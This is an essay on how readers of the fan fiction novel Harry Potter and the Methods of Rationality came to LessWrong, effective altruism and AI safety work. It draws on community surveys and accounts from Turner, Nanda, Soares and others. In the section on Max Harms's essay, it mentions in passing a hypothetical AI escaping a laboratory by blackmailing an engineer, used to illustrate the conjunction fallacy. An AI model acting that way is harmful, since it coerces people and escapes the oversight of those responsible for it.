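# First-hand accounts of entering AI safety through Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

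## The novel, the community around it and how many came by this route

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a fan fiction novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher best known for arguing that advanced AI could destroy humanity. He posted it in instalments on FanFiction.Net between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015. It has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words, and it is free to read.

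In this version of J. K. Rowling's story, Harry's aunt Petunia has married an Oxford professor, and the couple have brought Harry up at home on science and careful reasoning. He arrives at Hogwarts at eleven intending to find out how magic works, and runs experiments with Hermione Granger and Draco Malfoy. He gets Draco to doubt what his father taught him about blood purity, and comes to treat death as a problem that someone ought to solve. Yudkowsky works much cognitive science, philosophy and scientific method into the scenes. The plot is not about AI, and a reader could finish the story without learning Yudkowsky's occupation.

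### Whether Yudkowsky wrote it to recruit

Press accounts have presented the novel as a vehicle for promoting Yudkowsky's ideas and the community around them. There is real evidence for this, though most of it concerns what he did with his readers once he had them. He published the story under the pen name "Less Wrong", which is also the name of his forum. He used it to ask for donations to a charity that teaches courses based on his work. James D. Miller, an economist and acquaintance who had given money to Yudkowsky's AI institute, called the novel an "excellent marketing strategy" in 2012. Miller's reasoning was that Yudkowsky's warnings about AI sound like pseudoscience on first hearing, and that people who had absorbed the novel's lessons about thinking would be slower to dismiss them. (Miller also found the strategy "profoundly arrogant", since it assumes that more rational people will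 end up agreeing with Yudkowsky. He then said that Yudkowsky was right.)

Yudkowsky's account of the novel's origin is less strategic. He told Vice magazine in 2015 that he had been reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction when the plot "spontaneously burped itself into existence inside my mind". He said that if he had to rationalise the choice afterwards, the setting suits a curious thinker and many potential readers already know it. A recruiter might also give the second reason, but Yudkowsky offered it as an afterthought.

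Ten years later he talked at length with Gretta about writing the book, in *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore* (2025), and there he sounds like a novelist discussing his craft. He describes asking how to make each character awesome, down to Draco's two henchmen. He gave Hermione every trait of the "Mary Sue", the implausibly perfect heroine of bad fan fiction, and suspects that most readers never noticed. He describes Harry as his own eighteen-year-old self without the restraint, and with two role-playing-game scores, Wisdom and Constitution, swapped. Even here, Gretta points the novel's fans toward AI safety, opening the piece by urging them to pre-order Yudkowsky's forthcoming non-fiction book about the danger from AI.

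It seems clear enough that Yudkowsky wanted to spread the habits of thought he had been writing essays about. Nothing in his account of where the plot came from supports the much stronger claim that he planned the novel to recruit people to work on AI safety.

Readers have used the novel to recruit. When the results of LessWrong's 2013 survey came out, one commenter on the forum wrote of the novel, "I use it as a tool to encourage others to join." The largest such effort was Russian. In 2018 Mikhail Samin set out to print 1,000 copies of the Russian translation. His campaign involved 7,278 people and raised 11.4 million roubles (about $175,000), and he printed some 21,000 copies instead. He sent some to libraries and others to schools as prizes for winners of academic Olympiads.

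### Where a reader could go next

The nearest next step for readers was LessWrong, the forum on reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog where he wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson. His essays from those years make up the Sequences, which cover at great length the novel's themes of how human judgement goes wrong, what counts as evidence and when to change one's mind. They also discuss AI directly, which the novel does not.

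Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk from advanced AI and was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, is a charity that runs multi-day workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Yudkowsky used the novel to raise money for it. Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Its membership overlaps heavily with LessWrong's, and many of its members consider AI risk one of the most important problems to work on.

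A reader who wanted more could move from the novel to the forum, then to the Sequences or a local meetup, and then to a workshop, a research institute or an EA group. Nobody had to take these steps in order, and most people stopped early. The best evidence comes from the census that volunteers have run intermittently on LessWrong since 2009. In *2012 Survey Results*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2012) reported that 659 respondents had read all of the novel published by then, while 306 had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. Another 99 (8.4%) had not known that the Sequences existed until they read the survey question, and Alexander added a note telling them that the novel's author had written these essays. About 27% of respondents had attended a meetup.

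Even fewer people attended workshops. In the 2013 census, 105 people, or 6.4%, had attended a full CFAR workshop. A commenter who analyzed the 1,481 rows of public data from that year found 91 people who had done a full workshop and 85 who saw other members in person all the time. Thirty-seven people were in both groups, compared with about five expected by chance. The community had a small, heavily involved core and a very large number of online readers.

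### The counts

In the 2012 census, which was open for 23 days and drew 1,195 responses, Alexander asked people how they had come to LessWrong. The novel, then unfinished and less than three years old, had brought in 262 of them (22.1%). Another 265 (22.4%) had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias, 147 (12.4%) had come through friends, and 23.5% had come through links on other blogs.

In all, 849 respondents had read at least some of the novel, including 190 who had not finished it. At most 262 of them named it as their route to LessWrong, so at least 587 had found the site some other way and read the novel before or after. Having read the novel is therefore weak evidence that a respondent came to LessWrong through it.

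The following year's census was larger and had similar results. Of 1,636 respondents, 400 had come through the novel and 912 (again 55.7%) had read all of it.

The recent censuses, run since 2022 by a meetup organiser who writes as Screwtape, still include the question. Screwtape also arrived through the novel. The recent wording is "How did you find out about Less Wrong?", followed by a list of sources. The answers add up to the number of respondents, so each person chose one source.

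| LessWrong census | People in the base | Came through HPMOR |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,185 | 262 (22.1%) |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 400 (24.4%) |
| 2022 | 177 | 51 (28.8%) |
| 2023 | 523 | 149 (28.5%) |
| 2024 | 260 | 57 (21.9%) |

(The percentages for 2012 and 2013 include people who skipped the question and the later ones leave them out. For 2012 the difference is less than a point.)

The novel's share is no lower than it was in 2012. It was the largest single source in each of the three recent censuses, the last of which closed almost ten years after the final chapter. The second-largest source in 2023 and 2024 was Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten), with 16.3% and 17.3%. When the organisers have offered "other fiction" as an option, it has received about 1% of answers.

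The 2024 figure is between six and seven points lower than those for 2022 and 2023. A gap of that size between two random samples this big would be at the edge of what chance produces, and these samples are far from random, since they consist of people who noticed the census and chose to fill it in. *2022 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2023) had 186 respondents, 172 of whom responded in the first week, and people that keen may well be unusually fond of the novel. Asked for their favourite book of any kind, 15 of the 113 who answered named HPMOR, while five named the runner-up, *Hyperion*.

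The novel brought in a smaller share of recent arrivals than of earlier ones, as one would expect of a serial that ended in 2015. When Screwtape removed everyone with more than five years in the community from the 2023 census, 302 respondents were left, and 65 of them (21.5%) had come through the novel. By subtraction, so had 84 of the 221 longer-standing members (38%). The 38% is odd, because the 2012 and 2013 censuses put the share at under a quarter. Either the novel brought in a larger share of newcomers in the years just after those censuses, or the people it brought in have stayed in the community, or kept answering surveys, longer than everyone else. It isn't possible to tell which explanation is right from the published totals.

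Screwtape found that of 42 people in the 2024 census who had been around for a year or less, eight, or 19%, had come through the novel, one fewer than had come through Alexander's blog. With so small a sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to a third. The 42 also seems slightly off, since the same census records only 26 respondents with a year or less in the community. LessWrong's *Surveys* index lists another census that opened in December 2025, but as of June 2026 it listed no results for it.

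EA has its own regular survey, in which people report where they first heard of the movement. In 2014 LessWrong was the top answer, with 39.1%. By 2024 it had dropped to single digits, while 17.9% had heard of EA from someone they knew. The 2014 figure is probably too high. In the discussion of *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists: Results and Analysis*, a critic pointed out that LessWrong had put the survey on its main page, whereas Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, had not emailed it around. LessWrong readers were therefore probably overrepresented in the sample. The figure also does not directly measure the novel's reach, because someone who went from the novel to LessWrong and met EA there would correctly answer "LessWrong", and the survey would not record the novel's role.

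One person recalls that the question "Are you here because of HPMOR?" split a group at CFAR's 2014 reunion in half. That is about twice the novel's share in the previous year's census. The higher share isn't implausible, because Yudkowsky had been promoting CFAR to the novel's readers, and people who attend a reunion are more committed than people who fill in a web form. But it rests on a memory of a show of opinion in one group, and the recollection doesn't include a count. "Because of" also implies a stronger influence than "referred by", and "here" could have meant the reunion, CFAR or the whole community.

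The census figures measure how people found a website, not what they did for a living afterwards. They also don't show whether the novel changed these people or merely reached them first. Respondents could give only one answer, so someone who borrowed the novel from a friend and then looked up the author's forum had to choose between "friend" and "HPMOR".

The censuses included a question about work, which limits how many of the people referred by the novel could have been working in or studying AI. In 2012, 39 respondents gave AI as their field of work or study. Even if all of them had come through the novel, which is very unlikely, they would have made up 15% of the 262 who did. In 2024, from a much smaller sample, 41 respondents were in AI, about 15% of those answering, and 57 had come through the novel. The totals don't show how many people belonged to both groups, and "AI" as a field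 includes people building the systems as well as people worried about them. When asked in 2024 whether they had ever found a job or an employee through the LessWrong community, 34 of 268 respondents said they definitely had.

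## Accounts that call the novel a turning point

The censuses show how many people arrived through the novel, but almost all the evidence of how it affected them comes from their own accounts. Alex Turner has made the fullest case that it changed him a great deal. In 2021, while finishing a dissertation on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, he spoke to eight computer science students at Grinnell College, where he had graduated in 2016. In *Transcript*, the published script of the talk, he tells them that the advice he would have given himself in 2012 is to read HPMOR, and warns them that this will sound silly.

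### What Turner told the students

Turner says that as an undergraduate he worked hard for things he didn't really want. He thought he wanted a fancy car, though he doesn't like driving. He took a Bible he didn't care about to his dorm room because it counted as wholesome where he came from.

His altruism had worked in a similar way. When he felt guilty about the state of the world, he donated and recycled, and the guilt went away. He now thinks guilt is a bad measure of how much is left to do. Millions of people would starve that year whatever he did, and someone starving about 8,000 miles away is starving just as much as someone two feet away. He says he can't fix the problem by feeling more, because he is biologically incapable of caring nine million times as much as he would if his brother starved. So he ignores those feelings and tries to work out where he can make the biggest difference.

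Turner says the novel made him realise that he should care in this way. His claim is about the experience of reading it. Throughout a very long novel, he saw through the eyes of someone who cared like that and acted on it, and he came to think about what is good "without asking for permission". He can't mean that the novel gave him an argument he could have found nowhere else, because he told the students that an essay they had all read beforehand described the same kind of caring.

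He also says he was foolish, meaning that his way of reaching conclusions was bad, though he had energy and was willing to defy convention. He asked the students to imagine a machine-learning model that helps with research. Given a hypothesis, it finds one study in favour, and from then on it looks only for more evidence on the same side. Anyone would find such a tool maddening, and he told the students that they were like this themselves in some parts of their lives.

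His main example is AI. In 2014 he saw a news item about Elon Musk's worry that AI could cause extinction, and he rolled his eyes and kept scrolling. He had a strong opinion on a question he had never thought about. In 2018 he returned to the question, ignored the news coverage, looked for the best arguments on each side, and concluded that his first reaction had been completely wrong. He counts the four years in between as wasted.

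The novel gave Turner the idea that he should try to think better, which his cognitive psychology classes at Grinnell had not done. In the novel, Harry applies research from that field to his own thinking because he wants things he won't get if he reasons badly.

Turner explained why a story would succeed where a course failed by comparing it with the way Grinnell teaches programming. Students in the college's CS-151 course start by writing programs in a lab, rather than with category theory or abstract discussion of loop invariants (statements that stay true each time a program repeats a step), and this is how the beauty of the subject stays with them. He said HPMOR is the closest thing he knows to a lived experience of caring, at gut level, about improving the world.

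The comparison works better for the caring than for the thinking. In a lab, a student who has misunderstood something gets a program that doesn't run. A reader who has misunderstood something in a novel just turns the page, and Harry's inferences come out right or wrong because Yudkowsky has decided that they will. It would be easy to finish the book with a vivid idea of what a careful thinker is like and no more skill than before. Turner doesn't really claim otherwise. He says the book gave him "a sense that more is possible", which is a motive for getting better at something. (The phrase is also the title of an essay that Yudkowsky published on LessWrong in 2009. Turner came to Yudkowsky's essays through the novel, so he is partly describing the experience in words he learned afterwards.)

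Turner told the students that there are other ways to get the same benefits and that the book might not affect them as it had affected him, so they should try five or ten chapters. The talk went well. The students asked many questions about effective altruism and none about HPMOR, and Turner guessed that perhaps half of them had at least opened the novel's website.

### Which book did what

Turner read HPMOR in 2016, and he says he rethought AI in 2018. By his own account, then, he was still wrong about AI for a year or two after reading the book he credits with improving his thinking. He doesn't tell the students in the talk what happened in between.

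*How to become an AI safety researcher* (2022) adds some detail in a short account of Turner's career. It came out of a project at Nonlinear, an organisation in the effective altruism movement, and draws on interviews with eleven people about how they got into the field. According to his entry, Turner read HPMOR in 2016, while at college, and *Superintelligence* in 2017, after starting a PhD in artificial intelligence. *Superintelligence* is a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what could happen if machines became much more intelligent than people. It convinced Turner that AI safety was a big problem and that he should find out whether he was suited to working on it.

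He then taught himself a lot of mathematics from MIRI's research guide, a reading list for people who wanted to work on its research problems, and made a point of getting to know safety researchers. In 2018 he won an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley. His doctoral research until then had been unrelated to safety, and he changed both his topic and his supervisor.

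In the career summary, Bostrom's book convinces him and the novel appears only as a title and a date, while in the talk the novel changes his life and Bostrom's book isn't mentioned. The two accounts had different purposes. The career summary was a guide for people who wanted to enter the field and needed to know what to study and where to apply. The talk recommended the novel to undergraduates, most of whom would never work on AI safety.

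Turner explained the link between them in a reply to a reader of the script. HPMOR made him want to be more scholarly, and with Harry in mind, he asked for only science books for Christmas in 2017. He bought and read *Superintelligence*, which is why he works on AI risk. This also explains most of the disagreement over dates, since someone who picked up Bostrom's book around Christmas 2017 could reasonably date his change of mind to either year.

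In the same reply he says the novel also led him to the Sequences and through them to LessWrong, where he found AI risk, effective altruism and the techniques that CFAR teaches. He thinks the novel therefore deserves some of the credit for everything he has posted on the forum. But he doesn't know how much of this was incidental, or what would have happened if he had read the book a year earlier or later, which is why he had limited the talk to the benefits he got directly from reading it.

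This claim is more careful and more believable than "a fan novel made me an AI safety researcher". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* supplied the arguments about AI. It was one of the main books on the dangers, and Turner was by then a doctoral student in AI, so he might well have come across it without the novel. It is less obvious that he would have read it with an open mind, because in 2014 he had met the same worry and scrolled past it. If the novel made the difference, it did so by changing how he treated uncomfortable ideas and what he was prepared to give up once he believed one. Only Turner can judge that, and he is judging it from memory, several years later, as a committed member of the community that the novel led him to.

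### Readers who went on to the Sequences

Drake Morrison told his story in a comment introducing himself on LessWrong. He had already found the forum and been impressed by it, but when he tried to explain something he had read there to a friend, he couldn't. This bothered him enough that he decided to learn the material properly, and he began with HPMOR because he likes fantasy.

He devoured the novel and was stunned, he writes, by "how much I thought like Harry". He found in it things he had always felt but never managed to put into words. He then went straight on to the Sequences, which were hard to apply because he actually had to change his mind. The biggest test was his religion, which he had long had doubts about. He credits the Sequences with giving him the courage to face the questions that scared him most, and he stopped believing. He also reports being more confident and writing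 more, and he has put money on some of his goals through Beeminder, a service that charges users when they fall behind.

Morrison and Turner both describe a large change, but Turner saw in Harry someone he wanted to become, while Morrison saw himself. Morrison's reaction is also what one would expect from a reader who was already like Harry before reading the book. His big upheaval came with the essays. The novel led him to them and got him excited, but it is hard to say how much that mattered, because he had resolved to study the forum's ideas before he opened the novel. He doesn't mention AI. His account is about entering the community, which plenty of people have done without going on to work in AI safety.

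Another reader, replying to Turner's script, saw the novel as a teaser that showed what a rationalist could do and offered the reader the same power in real life. In this reader's account, the Sequences then made that offer concrete and "completely" changed their life for the better. Someone else in the same discussion had read the Sequences first and went through HPMOR mostly looking for examples of the techniques. To this reader, Turner's point about experiencing Harry's outlook from the inside was new. The novel's effect may depend a good deal on whether the reader already knows what it teaches.

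### Why a story might do this

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher and science fiction writer, set out a broader theory in his essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*, posted on 3 November 2025. He has a stake in its conclusion, since he published it in his fiction newsletter on the day his novel *Red Heart*, about China and artificial general intelligence, went on sale.

Much of the essay consists of examples. In 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenage hacker and a military computer nearly start a world war, and ordered a security review that led to the first federal directives against hacking. Harms read *Dune* growing up and became a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome people's present biological limits. He says that several people in AI safety credit his novel *Crystal Society* with making them aware of the risks. One of them commented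 that Harms's trilogy had explained a few important concepts and led them directly to Bostrom's work, a route close to Turner's.

Harms writes that people have cited HPMOR as central to bringing various AI researchers, including Turner, into work on existential risk. He also calls it "arguably" more important than the Sequences in growing and shaping the rationalist community, though he says in a footnote that he is sceptical of this. He came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical work, and he doesn't notice an obvious lean towards either the novel or the essays when people tell him how they got involved.

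Harms gives five reasons to expect stories to change minds in ways that non-fiction often can't. The first is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed claim more believable than a general one that includes it. "An AI escapes from a laboratory by blackmailing an engineer" can't be more probable than "an AI escapes from a laboratory", but it can sound more likely. Harms suspects this is because people who give details have usually had some contact with what they describe, and novelists give details all the time. He once assured someone at a party that the Disney corporation doesn't own Disney World, a mistake he had picked up from a science-fiction novel. The details in HPMOR could make Harry plausible in the same way, and Turner's testimony is largely about coming to believe that a person could think and care like Harry.

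Readers also resist ideas less in fiction. *Red Heart* includes several Chinese communists, and Harms could explore their views without wanting to shout at the page because they are only characters. When an essay makes the same points, readers see its author as an opponent. This fits Turner's account. He dismissed Musk's warning on sight, but HPMOR contained no warning about AI for him to dismiss. James Miller meant roughly the same thing when he praised the novel as marketing.

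Harms also thinks fiction holds attention better, since people can read three hundred pages of a thriller in a weekend, but most never read three hundred consecutive pages of dry non-fiction in their lives. He has met many laypeople who read all of *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI development written as a story, but would never have finished a technical paper half as long. The 2012 census partly supports him. Even on the forum that hosts the Sequences, far more people had kept up with the novel than had finished those essays.

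A novelist can also arrange the world to suit the point. Harms compares this to thought experiments in physics, which leave out whatever would distract from the principle. A novelist can write about AI models that want power without first establishing whether some current models really do. The world of HPMOR favours Harry's methods, since an eleven-year-old can learn something important there by running a few experiments on magic. Real research is mostly slower. A reader could come away understanding why experiments matter but greatly overestimating how often they produce important results.

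Finally, far more people respond to what is cool, exciting or funny than to statistics. Yudkowsky habitually asked how to make each character awesome, which would have helped the novel appeal to them. Harry makes careful reasoning look glamorous, and the reader who spoke of a teaser and an offer of power was plainly responding to that.

Harms calls these reasons a priori and offers them in support of the many people who say a story changed them. They make such testimony easier to believe by describing how it could be true, but they can't confirm any particular case. One commenter on the essay thought that self-reports understate the effect, because people are embarrassed to admit that a story shaped their career when they could cite a serious paper. Turner's warning that his advice would sound silly suggests the embarrassment is real. The same commenter pointed out that fiction persuades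 best when it isn't openly trying to teach, and that many people complain that HPMOR is openly trying to.

Harms concedes that for every person who chose a career because of a story, there are probably several who chose one for practical reasons or by chance. His brother-in-law grew up on the spy series *Alias* and set out to become a federal agent, but works in tech because that was where the good jobs were. Harms also allows that his love of *Dune* and his transhumanism might both come from some genetic disposition, in which case the novel may not have caused anything. His five reasons don't rule this out, since a story can be very good at changing minds even if a given reader was already heading in that direction.

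Harms is more worried that stories can also spread falsehoods. He says that everything that helps a story convey a truth, with the possible exception of lowering readers' defences, also helps it convey a falsehood, and that for every beautiful story that conveys a truth there is at least one almost as beautiful that conveys a falsehood. Film and television, for example, have taught many people that silencers make guns quiet. The danger is greatest where readers have little experience to check the story against, or where the error is in a background detail, and Harms singles out psychology, sociology and economics. Psychology is a large part of what HPMOR sets out to teach. Turner had taken courses in it, but a thirteen-year-old reader would mostly have to trust what Harry says.

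As a remedy, Harms recommends that authors mark the places where they are unsure and get readers to think a question through before the story answers it. Yudkowsky did something like this near the end of HPMOR. He ended chapter 113 with Harry facing immediate death and gave readers 60 hours to find him a way out using only what the story had already established. If they failed, they would get a shorter and sadder ending. Readers found a solution, but Turner, who read the book the following year, could turn to the next chapter without looking for one.

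## Accounts in which the novel was one early step

Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety, also read HPMOR, but the novel takes up about half a sentence in his account of how he entered the field. He runs a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, which means examining the inside of a trained neural network to work out what algorithms it has learned. He gave an early version of his account when he was an independent researcher, in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks*.

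He spent most of his childhood on maths. He was on the UK's International Mathematical Olympiad team and took the hardest pure maths courses he could at Cambridge, until he began to burn out on work that was abstract and, he felt, fairly useless. By then he was keen on effective altruism. He credits his university's EA society and things he had read when much younger, such as LessWrong and HPMOR, which he says holds "a very special place in my heart".

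Nanda was planning to go into finance but changed his mind close to the last minute. He gave himself at least a year to find out whether he could do anything useful about the risk from AI, and spent it on back-to-back internships at different labs. None of the research quite suited him, but by the end of the year he believed that there was important work to do and that the people already doing it hadn't solved the problem. He then got the chance to work at the AI company Anthropic under Chris Olah, whom he credits with more or less founding the field of interpretability.

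### What moved Nanda

The interviewer asked Nanda whether he had become more certain about the danger or had thought harder about the stakes. Nanda said both mattered, but many of his decisions were based on finding interpretability fun and seeming to be good at it, so he didn't have to settle whether AI risk was a big deal or an overwhelmingly enormous one. He had also changed his mind on some factual questions, and had a more coherent story of how the world could end up with human-level AI whose goals differ from people's. He called these changes secondary to the emotional side, and added that this might make him a bad rationalist.

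Nanda also describes himself as risk-averse and drawn to stable, respected careers. Having lots of friends who worked on the same problems made the conformist part of him much more comfortable. He calls this a "double-edged sword", because when everyone around you believes something, it is very hard to tell whether it's nonsense. He thinks it has been a good trade overall, but his friends could have made a mistaken career feel normal too, and he has no way of checking from the inside whether they did.

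In 2025 Nanda told the story again to 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, and this time he began with the novel. He called it only "this really good Harry Potter fan fiction" and said he came across it in about 2013, when he was around 14. It led him to EA and to reading about AI safety. These people seemed reasonable to him and he accepted their arguments, but he then did "absolutely nothing about this for a very long time".

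During those seven or so years, he did internships in quantitative finance, which he liked and still recommends to anyone who doesn't care about AI safety. He had looked at some of MIRI's mathematical work but couldn't see how it was useful, and still can't. Then he had a careers call with 80,000 Hours and came away annoyed that the adviser kept telling him to do AI safety. The call was still useful because the charity put him in touch with established researchers, who struck him as sane people with respectable jobs and whose work made sense to him. They also told him that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, had made new kinds of experiment possible. The pandemic had made his planned master's degree less attractive, and he had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street. He says it took him far too long to notice that he had more than two options, and that he could try AI safety and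 leave if it was terrible.

Readers might give his thanks for the call a little less weight because he was a guest on the charity's own podcast, but the detail about being annoyed makes them more credible.

When 80,000 Hours asked how he had done so much by 26, he also said his success was "mostly luck", meaning that he had joined a tiny field just before it grew. He was explaining how well he did in the field, not why he entered it.

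Nanda's two interviews are compatible, though the second gives HPMOR a larger part. In the first it is one of several things he read when young, and in the second it leads to everything else. His case is still almost the reverse of Turner's. Turner had dismissed the worry about AI and credits the novel with changing how he thought, whereas Nanda was persuaded at 14 but for years didn't act on it. He lacked a job he could imagine doing every day, and he found one through a phone call, some researchers, a new kind of model and a year of trying things. The novel may still have mattered, because someone who already accepts the arguments has more reason to join an EA society or book a careers call. But a Cambridge mathematician who wanted to do useful work could easily have met EA at university without it.

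### Eleven researchers who were not asked about the novel

HPMOR usually mattered to the people who tell stories about it. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, the 2022 guide that contains Turner's career summary, is a helpful comparison because it drew on interviews about careers in general. Of its eleven career summaries, only Turner's mentions HPMOR. Three of the eleven people named *Superintelligence* as particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three named writing by 80,000 Hours.

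Two of them were there before the novel came out, so they can't have come in through it. Justin Shovelain started reading about AI safety in around 2003, on a mailing list where Yudkowsky also wrote, and Ramana Kumar was reading LessWrong in its earliest days. Others took routes that had little to do with Yudkowsky. Ondrej Bajgar read an article about AI on the blog Wait But Why while studying maths. Vael Gates was doing a doctorate in neuroscience at Berkeley when an interest in computational models of the mind led to CHAI, and through it to EA, rationality and AI safety. Dan Hendrycks read Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality*, a work of academic philosophy, in high school, and at college took someone's suggestion to go into AI, which he chose over quantitative trading.

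The summaries cover institutions more than books. Seven of the eleven people went through a fellowship, internship or workshop at MIRI, CHAI or the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. John Wentworth had known about rationality and AI safety since college but spent five years as a data scientist. He quit a startup job in 2018, attended MIRI's summer fellowship and won a grant to do research. William Saunders read a lot of rationalist and EA material as a student, then took a master's degree and worked at Google for a year and a half before he started working on AI safety through the same MIRI programme.

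One in eleven is lower than the novel's share of around a quarter in the LessWrong censuses, but eleven people are too few for the difference to mean much. If a quarter of all AI-safety researchers had come to the field through the novel, a random group of eleven would still include at most one of them about one time in five.

The interviewer warns that the group wasn't random either and that readers should keep survivorship bias in mind, since people who tried the same routes and failed don't appear. One commenter noticed that nearly everyone interviewed had at least started a PhD. By the commenter's count, the same was true of only one in eight research staff at Redwood Research, five of eleven at MIRI and half at the Alignment Research Center. Nanda, who has only an undergraduate degree, would have been unusual in that group. A sample with so many academics could easily miss people who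 read a novel at 14 and later went straight into a lab.

The summaries also leave things out: three people named 80,000 Hours, but only two of the individual entries mention it. Others may therefore have read HPMOR, or even mentioned it, without it appearing in their entries. All eleven knew EA or the rationalist community, and most were active in one or both. The guide is good evidence that researchers can enter the field without the novel, but much weaker evidence of how many did.

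### "Nothing came of it"

In 2013, Nate Soares, now the president of MIRI, was a 23-year-old software engineer at Google. He introduced himself on LessWrong that year and described how often he had failed to take an interest in it.

In 2008 he read the essays on quantum physics that Yudkowsky had posted so far on Overcoming Bias, then moved on. In 2010 he found HPMOR, read up to the latest chapter, and followed the links to LessWrong, where he browsed for a while. "Nothing came of it," he writes. He had big ideas of his own about redesigning governments and wanted to write them down. Early in 2012 he came across the physics essays again, now on LessWrong, felt some nostalgia and moved on again.

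Later that year he was researching how to promote clear thinking, and LessWrong kept appearing in his search results. Around the same time he heard that HPMOR had been updated, which reminded him why the site felt familiar. He isn't sure exactly how, but some combination of the searches, the novel and nostalgia led him to look at the site properly. He read quickly through the Sequences, which introduced him to the idea that a powerful AI with the wrong aims could ruin the whole future. He had taken AI courses and assumed that anything of the kind was centuries away. He says he didn't need convincing, because he just hadn't considered the idea before.

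By this account, reading HPMOR did not bring Soares into AI safety at the time, but the book helped a little as a reminder more than two years later.

He told the story at greater length in *On saving the world*, which starts with his Catholic childhood. At eight he was baffled that adults who claimed to have God's instructions did so little about them. At about fourteen he learned how the American government works, was appalled, and decided to save the world. Novels helped him, first *The Phantom Tollbooth*, a children's book that had taught him not to be put off when adults call something impossible. In 2005 a teacher gave him *Ishmael*, whose author also wanted to save the world, and on a larger scale. He says he discovered LessWrong through research for his own website, and he doesn't mention HPMOR there.

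The introduction is probably the more accurate account, because he wrote it within months of the events. He had a reason to mention the book, since he was writing for a forum full of HPMOR readers, but it plays only a small part even in that account.

Soares distrusted his own enthusiasm. He had just concluded that he'd spent nearly a decade on the wrong problem, and he didn't want to jump at the next one merely because it was bigger. He also knew that having learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky biased him towards Yudkowsky's view of it. So he tried to start again from nothing, read widely, and by July 2013 had come to agree with MIRI's conclusions. In June 2015, five years after first reading HPMOR, he told the EA Forum that he had just taken over as MIRI's executive director.

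Much later, in *Interview with Nate Soares*, Raskin asked Soares about science fiction, and he picked out *Ender's Game*, which he had read when he was about 11. He liked that it showed children his age with initiative and skills, while he was sitting through the same biology lessons repeatedly in rural Vermont. Since the question was about science fiction, it isn't surprising that HPMOR didn't come up. Still, the stories that Soares says formed him are ones he read as a boy, whereas he was about 20 and already had his mission when he found HPMOR.

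Other LessWrong members have described the same pattern of finding the site, leaving and coming back later. One had read Yudkowsky's explanation of Bayes' theorem about four years earlier, learned something from it and left. A link to HPMOR brought this person back, but an essay on quantum mechanics made them sure they would stay. Another had read many of Yudkowsky's essays and agreed with them, then closed the browser and forgotten them. This reader got a feel for LessWrong only after reading HPMOR, then returned to the site and started devouring the Sequences. The novel came late for this second reader but mattered a lot, so how early someone read it is a poor guide to how much it influenced them.

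### The forum behind the links

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, describes what readers found when they followed those links. In the *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he says HPMOR brought much more activity to the site while Yudkowsky was writing it. After the novel ended in 2015, Yudkowsky stepped back from the forum, and it declined quickly in 2016 and 2017. One angry user was creating hundreds of fake accounts a day to downvote people he disliked. The site ran on an old copy of Reddit's code that gave the moderators almost no way to stop him, and they spent hours a day undoing the damage by hand.

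Habryka had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism during college and had just quit. On a New Year's Eve walk, while trying to decide what to do with his life, he told Matthew Graves that he might revive LessWrong. Graves turned out to be in charge of it and told him to go ahead. Habryka rebuilt the software, though he says he wasn't very good at coding when he started. He also promised the main contributors that he would keep the site healthy for five years, because he had concluded that people wouldn't write for a forum they expected to decline.

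So a reader who finished HPMOR and clicked through to the forum would have found it busy in 2013 but failing in early 2017. Turner read the book in 2016 and found his way into the community anyway, but others may have seen the state of the site and left, and they wouldn't have written about it.

Habryka says LessWrong had a huge effect on his early career, partly for mundane reasons. People on the forum were working out which jobs would earn the most money to give away, and they repeatedly settled on software engineering in the United States. He thought he could earn perhaps three times as much there as in Germany, and this was one of his main reasons for wanting to move. He would give the Sequences, probably his favourite piece of writing, to someone who wants to think about questions as large as human extinction.

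### Arriving from the other direction

EA members sometimes swap stories of how they joined, and one member was delighted by how many of the stories begin with HPMOR. This person had started with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets, and from there found EA, then LessWrong, and finally HPMOR, so the novel didn't bring them in.

Another member, who describes themselves as "a pretty easy sell", gave an account that doesn't include HPMOR. They had worried about poverty, animals and extinction since childhood, and had worked out a version of utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, before reading about it. A first-year philosophy course assigned two essays by Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about poverty and animals inspired much of EA. They then founded their college's EA club while still knowing little about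 the movement, and later picked up rationalist ideas from a friend.

These stories show that the steps can come in almost any order, and that a college course or a charity can be the early step that the novel was for Nanda. The stories were volunteered, so they can't establish which order is most common.

### Sonia Joseph

Sonia Joseph first read HPMOR at 14, about the same age as Nanda, and read it four times in her teens. Bloomberg Businessweek (2023) opened a feature with her story. She was a neurodivergent, ambitious Indian American who felt out of place at her high school in suburban Massachusetts. "I loved it," she told the magazine, and said the story "very much appeals to smart outsiders".

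She looked for more by the same author and found Yudkowsky's warnings about AI. She then became interested in rationalism, and later in effective altruism. Nanda's steps came in a similar order, but he remembers finding the arguments reasonable, while she talks about the kind of person the book appeals to. Her remark is closer to what Soares says about *Ender's Game*. She and Soares were bright children who didn't fit in where they were, and each came to love a book about a gifted child who is given something important to do.

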